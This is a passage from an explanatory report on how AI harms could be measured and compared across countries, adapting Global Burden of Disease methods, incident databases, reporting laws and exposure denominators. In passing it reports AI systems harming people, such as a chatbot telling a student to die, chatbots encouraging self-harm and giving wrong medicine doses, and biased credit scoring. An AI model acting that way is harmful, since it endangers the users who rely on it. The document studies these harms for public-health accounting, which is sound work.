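# Measuring and comparing the harm AI systems cause across countries

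## How burden-of-disease accounting works

A health ministry, or an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO), might want to know how much harm of each kind AI systems caused in each country last year. A table could show this, with one row per country and columns for fraud, unsafe advice from chatbots, misinformation and any other harms of concern. The entries would have to be comparable, so that a reader could see whether Kenya suffered more harm per person than Norway, and whether fraud or bad advice did more damage. Nobody appears to have published such a table. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that epidemiologists have established protocols for studying air pollution, nutrition, tobacco and social media, but none for AI.

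Parts of this kind of accounting exist for AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out a way to track an AI risk over time by estimating the total harm and the exposure, or opportunity for harm to occur, in successive periods. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a repository of AI incidents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to compare types of harm by severity and frequency together. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest. The score is a version of the Gini index, which measures how concentrated a quantity is, so it helps set priorities among types of harm but does not measure the amount of harm in any country.

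Public health has had a table of the wanted kind since the 1990s, and an account of AI harm would probably copy it.

### The Global Burden of Disease study

The burden of disease is the total health a population loses to a disease, injury or risk factor in a given period. The most ambitious estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle coordinates. Its latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong et al., 2025), covers 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023. More than 14,000 collaborators contributed, and the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies funded it. The study estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion years of healthy life in 2023, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 2.57 to 3.08 billion. That interval is about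 half a billion years wide, more than twice the burden of ischaemic heart disease, the largest single disease in the study.

The World Bank commissioned the first global burden-of-disease study in 1992, for a report recommending cost-effective packages of health care to countries at different levels of development. According to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020), Chris Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at WHO carried out the study with a network of over 100 scientists, covering more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions. The Bank needed a measure for comparing health across countries, as *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* explains, and it also had to weigh very different conditions against each other.

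Death counts miss much of the harm from illnesses that disable people without killing them. *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework* (Lopez, 2005) notes that societies spend heavily on conditions such as depression and musculoskeletal disease, which rarely appear as causes of death. When ill health was counted alongside early death, depression ranked fourth in the world for 1990, with 50.8 million lost years of healthy life, ahead of ischaemic heart disease with 46.7 million. All of depression's lost years came from living with the illness. The same reasoning applies to AI, because most of the harm people report from it is not fatal, such as a drained bank account or a bad night after a chatbot conversation.

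It has mattered which institution produces the figures. Murray worked at WHO from 1998 to 2003 and then argued for an independent agency. He said that the statistics also measure the performance of WHO's own departments and that member states press WHO to accept biased data. IHME opened in 2007 with a ten-year grant of $105 million from the Gates Foundation. WHO joined IHME's first round but withdrew before publication because it could not get full access to the data and methods. The two bodies' estimates sometimes differed widely. For 2010, IHME estimated 1.24 million deaths from malaria, while WHO's estimate at the time was 655,000. Mathers, who ran WHO's side of this work and is a party to the dispute, concedes part of Murray's point. He recalls substantial pressure from some member states, which senior management once did not fully resist. An agency that ranked countries by AI harm could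 expect similar pressure, and it might also depend on AI companies for data about who uses their systems.

### Years lost and years lived in poor health

The study's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and it has two components.

Years of life lost (YLL) = number of deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

Years lived with disability (YLD) = number of new cases × duration in years × disability weight

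DALYs = YLL + YLD

The life expectancy in the first formula comes from a reference table. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *What is disease burden?* explains that researchers build the table from the lowest death rates observed anywhere and apply it to men and women in all countries. A death at 30 therefore counts as the same number of lost years in Chad as in Japan, whatever the local life expectancy. *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) gives the reference used in the 2015 round as 86.6 years, so the death of a newborn added 86.6 DALYs. The original study gave less weight to years further in the future, and less to the years of the young and the old. Both choices drew criticism, and by 2015 every lost year of life counted the same.

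A disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) that measures how bad a health state is. Researchers derive the weights mainly from surveys in which people compare descriptions of health states, and they use the same weights in every country. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.004, and an acute episode of schizophrenia has the highest weight assigned, 0.778. Most conditions fall between 0.1 and 0.5.

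Suppose a cause kills one person 40 years before the reference life expectancy and leaves ten others living for two years each in a state with a disability weight of 0.2. The death contributes 1 × 40 = 40 years of life lost. The ten survivors contribute 10 × 2 × 0.2 = 4 years lived with disability, for a total of 44 DALYs. Each survivor would have to spend 20 years in that state for their combined loss to equal the loss from the one death.

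When many people live with a condition, years lived with disability can exceed years of life lost. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health gives a simplified example for epilepsy in Norway in 2021. About 24,000 people had the disease, and applying a single disability weight of 0.22 to all of them gives 5,280 years lived with disability. The 91 deaths, at 31 years each, add 2,821 years of life lost. The total is 8,101 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), about 65% of which are years lived with disability.

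The epilepsy calculation leaves out duration because it uses a second version of the formula, which the study adopted in its 2010 round. This version multiplies the number of people living with a condition at a given time by the condition's weight. Under it, the ten survivors above would add 2 DALYs in each of two years, whereas the first version counts all 4 in the year they fell ill. The choice may make little difference for a long-established disease, but it could matter a good deal for AI because the systems in use change from year to year. Counting new cases places the harm in the year a system caused it, while counting existing cases spreads it into later years, when that system may no longer be on the market.

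A DALY total also measures a distance from an ideal. Campbell observes that, with the 86.6-year reference, a person who dies at 80 adds 6.6 DALYs, however healthy their life was. No ministry could prevent all of that loss, and the total does not show what caused it. The study needs a further calculation to attribute the loss to causes, and measuring harm from AI would mostly depend on that calculation.

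### Diseases and risk factors

The study's disease tables list each death under one cause. This convention comes from the death certificate, on which a physician separates the condition that started the fatal sequence from conditions that contributed to the death. *The Swedish cause of death register* quotes the international definition of this underlying cause: the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", or the circumstances of the accident or violence that caused a fatal injury. Because each death has only one underlying cause, the rows of the table add up to the total number of deaths.

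A smoker's death certificate will usually give lung cancer, heart disease or chronic lung disease as the cause, rather than smoking, so researchers work out tobacco's part afterwards. *Estimating mortality attributable to alcohol or tobacco* describes the underlying causes on death certificates as the usual starting point, and cites a US Surgeon General's report that established 21 causes of death as attributable to smoking. Researchers then attribute a share of the deaths from each cause to tobacco. This share is the attributable fraction, the part of a harm that would not have occurred under a chosen counterfactual (the situation with which the actual one is compared). For tobacco, Lopez gives the counterfactual as a population of lifelong non-smokers.

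In a hypothetical country, 1,000 people die of lung cancer and 2,000 of heart disease, and 800 of the lung cancer deaths and 300 of the heart disease deaths would not have occurred without smoking. The risk-factor table lists 1,100 deaths from smoking. The disease table still lists all 3,000 deaths, including those 1,100. Nobody can say which 300 heart patients died because of smoking, but the estimate describes the population, so it can be good even when no individual case can be decided.

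Risk factors also overlap, so their shares cannot simply be added together. Hay and colleagues attribute 28.9% of all DALYs in 2023 to behavioural risks such as smoking, 18.1% to metabolic risks such as high blood pressure and 16.0% to environmental and occupational risks. These shares add up to 63%, but the three groups combined account for only 45.5% of DALYs. Either not smoking or having normal blood pressure might have prevented a stroke in a smoker with high blood pressure, so the stroke counts towards both risks. Similarly, if AI were responsible for a fifth of a country's total fraud losses, lax identity checks at banks could still be responsible for nine-tenths of that total.

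AI looks much more like a risk factor, such as smoking, than a cause of death, such as lung cancer. If someone takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice and dies, the cause of death is poisoning. If a chatbot persuades someone to put off seeing a doctor, and they die as a result, the cause is the disease the doctor would have treated. A suicide after months of conversation with an AI companion is recorded as self-harm. The death certificate probably wouldn't list AI as the underlying cause in any of these cases. Parikh and colleagues reach a similar view from epidemiology, arguing that AI is now a determinant of health and that its study should borrow from research on air pollution.

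Air pollution also shows how rarely a risk factor is listed in the record of an individual death. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old girl in London, died after an asthma attack in February 2013. In December 2020, after a coroner had reopened the case, an inquest concluded that exposure to excessive air pollution had contributed to her death. That was the first time air pollution was listed as a cause of death in the United Kingdom, according to the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) in *Communicating the adverse effects of air pollution on health progress report*. A count based on earlier British death records would therefore have found no deaths from air pollution, yet Hay and colleagues attribute 8.2% of the world's DALYs in 2023 to particulate matter pollution.

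Records can include a direct question about a risk factor. *Tobacco-Related Mortality among Persons with Mental Health and Substance Abuse Problems* reports that since January 1989, death certificates in the US state of Oregon have included a question on whether tobacco contributed to the death, with the options "yes", "probably", "no" and "unknown". A similar question about AI is conceivable but would be harder to answer, because a physician can often learn from the family or the notes that a patient smoked, but is much less likely to learn what the patient typed into a chatbot.

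The comparison with tobacco has limits. Parikh and colleagues stress that AI can improve health as well as damage it, and that developers keep changing it between measurements. Zero exposure is a less obvious baseline for AI than for cigarettes, where it is plainly the healthiest level. A world without AI might have fewer cloned-voice scams but more missed diagnoses. A simple count of incidents may work well when AI's part is direct enough to establish case by case, as in a crash caused by a self-driving car's software, but it would miss most of the harm that works through people's decisions.

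### What an AI version would need

The burden study by Hay and colleagues used more than 120,000 data sources for diseases and injuries, and more than 55,000 for exposure to risk factors. It used over 3,800 more to estimate how much the risk factor increases the chance of the outcome in each of 676 risk-outcome pairs. An account of AI harm would need its own version of all three kinds of data, and none is readily available.

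| Ingredient | In the burden study | A question it raises for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | An international classification of diseases and injuries | Does a scam count if the fraudster used AI only to translate the message? |
| Records | Death registers, disease registries, surveys, hospital data | Who would note that the bad advice came from a chatbot? |
| Exposure | Surveys of smoking and diet, satellite data on air quality | How many people, conversations or decisions did the system reach? |
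| Causal share | Trials and long-term studies of people with and without the risk | Would the victim have lost the money anyway? |
| Estimates for places without data | Statistical models that draw on other countries | What should a country with no complaints register be assumed to have lost? |
| Common unit | The DALY | How many lost savings accounts equal one death? |

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* illustrates how far the measurement of AI harms still is from burden-of-disease accounting. There is rarely a single authoritative source of data on an AI harm, so the framework falls back on databases of news reports, which give a lower bound, then proxy measures, and then an expert's plausible range.

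Even with complete data, the DALY would cover only part of what the ministry asked about. The burden study measures health loss, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health states that this excludes effects on income and productivity. If a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, her case adds to the total only if she becomes ill as a result.

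## What counts as one AI harm, and which harms get recorded

The pensioner's stolen savings are included in a count of AI harm only if the definition in use covers them and someone records the case. Death registers handle both problems reasonably well, but AI harm has several competing definitions and no register.

Three cases show how the definitions differ. A fraudster clones the voice of a pensioner's grandson and persuades the pensioner to send money. A chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. A bank's credit model gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, who never learn why the bank turned them down.

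### Competing definitions

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which are actual harms, from AI hazards, which are potential ones. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* quotes the OECD's method, which defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a set of harms. The OECD has a further category of serious incidents for outcomes such as a death. The word "indirectly" makes the basic definition broad enough to cover all three cases, and perhaps also a scam in which the fraudster wrote the script himself and used AI only to translate it.

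The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower test. Its AI Harm Framework requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. The cloned voice would pass, because the voice itself deceived the pensioner, but the translated script probably would not. CSET also separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no material effect. The stolen money is tangible, while the credit model's bias would probably count as intangible, at least until someone obtained the bank's decisions and compared postcodes. CSET says data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. A count limited to tangible harm would therefore be more reliable, but it would lean towards injuries and lost money.

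Definitions also differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, but a pharmacist catches the mistake and the patient isn't harmed. Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard rather than an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, would count it as an incident, which it defines as "an alleged harm or near harm event". A country that used the database's definition would therefore report more incidents than one that used the OECD's, even if chatbots made the same mistakes in both.

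The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* is meant to reduce such differences. It offers 29 criteria for reporting an incident, which countries can adopt while adapting their responses to domestic law. The OECD's definitions also let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address. This probably makes the definitions easier to adopt, but two countries could both follow them and still count different things.

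Even people who share a definition can disagree about what a report describes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150, agreement between coders on the category of harm was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. In one hard case, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The team filed the case under loss of rights and freedoms instead of physical harm, because he was not physically injured.

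### Duties to report

A legal duty to report could settle some of these questions, at least within one jurisdiction. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable models), who report to the EU's AI Office.

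It is not entirely clear whether the Article 73 duty has begun. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the duty may already apply legally. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027.

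Article 55 of the EU AI Act still applies. The amendments leave the existing duties on general-purpose models in place, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. But Article 55 has not yet produced a reliable count of incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a November report that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission apparently had to ask for both facts, which a table comparing countries would need.

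In the United States, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act also require incident reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework*, both laws cover only a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. The paper identifies no other jurisdiction that, as of May 2026, required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. Neither the EU nor the two states require the reports to be published, so a researcher comparing countries might never see them.

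| | Cloned-voice scam | Wrong dose from a chatbot | Credit model and postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Yes if it harms the patient, otherwise a hazard | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, even as a near miss | Yes, once somebody alleges it |
| CSET AI harm | Yes, if the AI's part is direct enough | Yes, as actual or potential harm | Yes, probably as intangible harm |
| EU duty to report | Probably not | Perhaps, if the patient dies and the model counts as a systemic risk | Yes once the high-risk rules apply, if it breaches fundamental rights |
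| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |

The credit model fits the EU's reporting duty best, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. But it is also the case people are least likely to notice. The provider would have something to report only if the bank's choice of postcodes stood in for something the law protects, such as ethnic origin, and somebody found that out.

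### How the databases count

Because so little reporting is compulsory, researchers mostly rely on three public databases, all of which draw heavily on the news. Volunteers send mainly news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as a distinct incident. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read.

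The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. It takes clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. By mid-2026 it held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can count as a second incident.

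The third source is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. Like the AI Incident Database, it collects incidents directly instead of clustering news reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three sources. They screened out reports in the OECD monitor that described no actual harm from AI, merged duplicates, and treated later lawsuits or investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two sources. Where records gave both the database's date and the date the harm began, the database's date was a median of 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases at least 485 days later. A yearly table based on database dates would therefore put many harms in the wrong year.

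Duplicate and composite entries can greatly inflate the count of a particular harm. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a search for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal ideation or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025. Many were duplicates or composite stories, which discuss a general pattern instead of a particular event. After the researchers removed both, three individual cases remained, with four people harmed.

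The AI Incident Database returned only 12 entries for the same year, but the estimated number of harms in them ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Almost all of these harms came from two composite entries. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal ideation, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. The count for one country in one year could be four or a hundred thousand, depending on which database a researcher used and how they treated the two composite entries.

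### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

Most harms never reach a database at all. *A pragmatic classification framework* sets out six filters that a harm has to pass:

1. **Detection:** the harm happens in a way that someone can detect.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises that an AI system failed or played a part.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
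5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition.

The pensioner will probably detect her loss within days, but it may not be attributed to AI, because she might never learn that the voice was synthetic. The wrong dose is also unlikely to be attributed to AI, since the doctor who treats the poisoning will rarely learn about the chatbot.

The credit model's harm may never be detected. Each applicant sees only a refusal, and only someone who can compare thousands of decisions can see the pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework* gives a similar model in a non-English-speaking country as an example of a harm that databases are likely to miss. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist reports it, and a new system replaces the old one before anyone identifies the problem. A shocking reply from a chatbot in the United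 States is much more likely to be recorded, especially if it goes viral and the company apologises.

A harm is recorded only if it passes every filter, so differences in countries' pass rates multiply. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in each of two countries. At each filter, 80% of the remaining cases pass in one country and 50% in the other.

Country A: 1,000 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 262 entries

Country B: 1,000 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 16 entries

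The database would show about 17 times as much harm in country A, although the true amounts are equal. These pass rates are hypothetical, but the gap between them does not seem unrealistically large for a country with a large technology press and one without.

Companies may know about AI failures that no journalist has found, and they could disclose them. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how often companies do this in the United States, where listed companies must tell investors about material risks. They matched 1,901 incidents with the filings the company made before and after each one. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the filings didn't mention even the general type of risk.

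The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk. Such omissions don't necessarily break the rules, because the legal test is whether a risk would matter to an investor, but they make company filings a poor substitute for a register of harm.

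### Comparing countries

A country may have few entries because AI has caused little harm there, perhaps because few people use it. It may also have few entries because few of its journalists cover technology, or because they write in a language that the databases' contributors do not read. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation tools to find foreign stories, but Jiao and colleagues describe the sources behind all three databases as predominantly English-language. Readers cannot tell from the number of entries which explanation is right.

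News coverage also varies between countries that do publish a lot in English. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI they described. The table shows four of the seven types of risk and gives the share of each country's articles that covered each one. An article could cover more than one type.

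| Country | Malicious use | Misinformation | Discrimination and toxic content | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 34.5% |
| India | 34.5% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 15.4% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 18.9% | 24.2% | 44.6% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 18.4% | 21.2% | 36.8% |
| United States | 31.1% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 37.3% |

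The differences were statistically significant for every type of risk except privacy and security. Discrimination took up a much smaller share of the coverage in India than in Israel or South Africa. AI systems in India may discriminate less, or Indian editors may be less interested in the subject. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's post-apartheid debates and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain the higher shares in those two countries. If so, the shares would partly reflect what journalists already cared about, and a biased credit model in Johannesburg would be more likely to be recorded in a database than the same model in Mumbai.

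Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to the patient with the wrong dose, received the least coverage, appearing on average in 8.3% of a country's articles. Databases built on news may therefore be especially likely to miss cases of unsafe advice, although a wrong dose could also be classified as misinformation.

Within a country, coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. Right-leaning US outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 24.9%, but the harms they described often differed. For example, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, and left-leaning ones about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. A database's count of "discrimination incidents" would depend on which outlets it drew on.

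The study's researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links, and US outlets supplied well over half of the articles they analysed. They also excluded articles in languages other than English, a serious omission for India and South Africa. Still, all six countries have a sizeable English-language press, so coverage probably varies more across the whole world than among these six.

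Researchers who use the databases often do not compare countries. Jiao and colleagues did not record the country of any of their 1,331 incidents, and they warn against reading their figures as global. About 86% of those incidents came from the OECD monitor, so the way it collects incidents largely determines the result. A platform can also appear many times for a single failure.

Recording the country would require deciding which country to record. In the Turkish case, the company was American and the victims were in Turkey. The ministry's table should list that harm under Turkey, because it is meant to show what each population suffered, but a database organised around companies would list it under the United States. Company records would be little help with other incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US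 securities regulator, and five large American companies accounted for 76% of the incidents they could match.

### What incident databases are good for

Despite these problems, the databases can still be useful. *A pragmatic classification framework* defends them as a lower bound on the true amount of harm, arguing that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably stays below the true total for most kinds of harm.

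Treating database counts as a lower bound seems right for broad categories such as fraud, where the databases hold a tiny part of the total. It is less safe for narrow categories, because the AI Incident Database accepts allegations and near misses, and a single composite entry, like the one in the self-harm search, can add thousands of unconfirmed harms. A careful lower bound would include only individual cases with reasonable evidence that the harm occurred and that AI played a part.

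Lower bounds also cannot rank countries. If one country has 40 confirmed cases and another has 4, the second could easily have 400 in total. A lower bound is most useful to a ministry that wants to know whether a harm exists in its country, or whether an official estimate is implausibly low. *A pragmatic classification framework* proposes lower bounds for trend estimates, but at present they rarely affect even those, because the recorded numbers are so far below the likely totals.

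The stronger argument for the databases is that they reveal harms nobody had thought to count. CSET gives earlier detection of emerging harms as one reason to monitor incidents. In their work on children, Jiao and colleagues began with harm categories from earlier research, most of it about adults. Some cases did not fit, so they added types such as sexualisation, compulsive use and dependency on a chatbot. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. In one, at a school in Almendralejo in Spain, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so a survey of its users would have missed them.

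Journalists can also uncover harms that are hard to notice, like those in the credit model example. Allaham and colleagues point to the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands, which investigative reporters helped expose. Once such a case is public, other countries know what to look for, and a statistical office could examine benefit or loan decisions directly instead of waiting for newspapers to investigate.

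## Measuring exposure to AI

Suppose a statistical office counted the wrong doses that chatbots recommended in its country, and the number doubled in a year. The chatbots may have become worse, or twice as many people may have asked them about medicines. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that better detection or reporting could also explain the rise if the count was incomplete. These explanations call for different responses, and the office cannot distinguish between them from the count alone.

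The office also needs to measure exposure to harm, because the harm rate is harm divided by exposure.

Harm per resident = exposure per resident × harm rate

The ministry's table would show the left-hand side of the formula, and the right-hand side helps to explain it. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 63.4% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 30.2% in Italy. If chatbots harmed the same number of people per resident in both countries, a user in Italy would have faced about twice the risk of a user in Singapore. The formula can also be used to estimate harms that nobody can count, by multiplying a country's exposure by a harm rate measured elsewhere.

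### Choosing a denominator

Self-driving cars are the easiest case, because the harms are crashes and the exposure is miles driven. Santoro considers them the only kind of AI that largely avoids the denominator problem. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counts 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles even though the count nearly doubled, because estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million.

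Even here, the researchers had to estimate the mileage, using figures from an industry association and milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced. For 2025 they needed Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, and they averaged the results from two figures, 49% and 68%. The 68% figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 incidents per million miles with the 49% share alone, and about 7.5 with the 68% share. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

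There is no agreed measure of exposure to deepfakes. Santoro suggests counting the synthetic files, the people who see them, or the settings in which they could do harm. Counting files would treat a cloned voice that reaches one pensioner the same as a fake video that reaches a million voters. Attempted fraud is also hard to count because fraudsters don't report their failures. When the framework's researchers looked at deepfake investment scams in the United States, the most reliable exposure figure they found was the share of adults who use the internet. That share has stayed at 96% since 2023, so dividing the number of scams by it gives a rate with the same trend as the number itself.

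Hiring software is so common that the share of companies using it is a poor measure of exposure to AI. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. A useful denominator would be the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, but employers don't have to disclose this number and vendors don't report it.

A hospital could measure exposure to AI in at least three ways. It could count every model output, including risk scores that no clinician reads. It could count AI-assisted decisions, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Or it could count patient encounters in which any AI system was active. The table compares these counts for two invented hospitals that each recorded 30 harmed patients in a year.

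| Denominator | Hospital A | Harms per 100,000 | Hospital B | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 3,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 60 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 150 | 40,000 | 75 |

Hospital B looks three times as dangerous as hospital A when harms are counted per output, but half as dangerous when they are counted per encounter. The two rates differ because hospital A's software produces 150 outputs per encounter and hospital B's produces only 25. A hospital could also lower its rate per output by installing a system whose alerts everyone ignores, since those alerts would add outputs without changing the number of harms.

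AI-assisted decisions seem the best of the three denominators, because that is where AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records do not flag these decisions, although better logging could fix that. Encounters are easier to approximate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. Santoro also wants hospitals to break down the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a high rate in one group.

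### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exposure to AI, borrowing from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air and personal exposure is the amount a person takes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a drug dose. Ambient exposure comes from algorithms that rank search results, triage emergency patients or score credit applications, and it affects people who have never chosen to use AI. A survey of chatbot users would therefore miss loan applicants whom a bank's model turned down. Ambient exposure to AI is not tied to a place as air pollution is, so one model update can change the exposure of millions of people in many countries.

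The pensioner who received the cloned-voice call fits neither category neatly, because she did not use AI and no institution applied an algorithm to her. Her exposure depends on how many fraudsters clone voices and whom they call. Under the pragmatic framework, researchers could roughly estimate it by combining census data on age with surveys of how often scammers contact people.

Surveys can also measure personal exposure. Parikh and colleagues use data from AmeriSpeak, a nationally representative survey of 1,163 US adults by the research organisation NORC. The survey found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Only 17% of adults used AI for health, a category that included symptom checkers and fitness apps. The share was 30% among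 Black adults, 16% among White adults and 9% among Hispanic adults, although the samples for some groups were small.

General adoption would therefore be a poor denominator for unsafe medical advice. It would overstate the exposed population by a factor of more than three and would not show which groups were most exposed. In surveys, people misjudge how much they use digital services. Company logs avoid this problem but cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They also know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes, so even good figures on use would not yet give a harm rate.

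### Why the usual assumptions fail

Epidemiologists usually estimate a harm rate by comparing exposed people with unexposed people. This comparison relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's exposure not affect another person's outcome and that the exposure be the same for everyone who has it. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both conditions.

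The first condition fails because algorithms learn from groups. What one teenager does on a platform can change what it shows their classmates. Suppose heavy use of an app raises the rate of depression by 10 percentage points among users, and the altered feeds raise it by 4 points among their less active classmates. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of 6 points, understating the harm to the users and missing the harm to their classmates.

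The second condition fails because chatbots tailor their answers. Two people who smoke 20 cigarettes a day have roughly similar exposures, but two people who talk to a chatbot for an hour a day may receive quite different advice. Updates can also change what each person is exposed to over time. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would follow adolescents for 12 months to see whether chatbot use leads to depression, but the chatbot might change before the study ends.

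Measurement is still possible, since researchers who study infectious diseases already deal with effects that spread from person to person. The more serious problem for a cross-country table is that a harm rate measured in one country may not apply in another. A chatbot may answer less reliably in Swahili than in Norwegian. Rules also differ: Parikh and colleagues note that China requires platforms to let users opt out of recommendation algorithms, while many low- and middle-income countries have no AI-specific regulation. One user in Kenya may therefore not represent the same amount of exposure as one user in Norway.

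### Following harm and exposure over time

The pragmatic framework avoids some of these difficulties by focusing on how harm and exposure change within one population. It begins with a question of the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the wrong dose, the question might be "Among adults in Norway (S) who ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine (O), how many take a harmful dose on its advice (R) per calendar year (T)?" S and O define the exposure, and R defines the harm. To write the question, researchers have to decide whether they are counting people or conversations, and whether a wrong answer counts if nobody acts on it.

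The researchers then estimate harm (H) and exposure (E) separately for two periods.

Change in harm rate = (H₂ ÷ H₁) ÷ (E₂ ÷ E₁)

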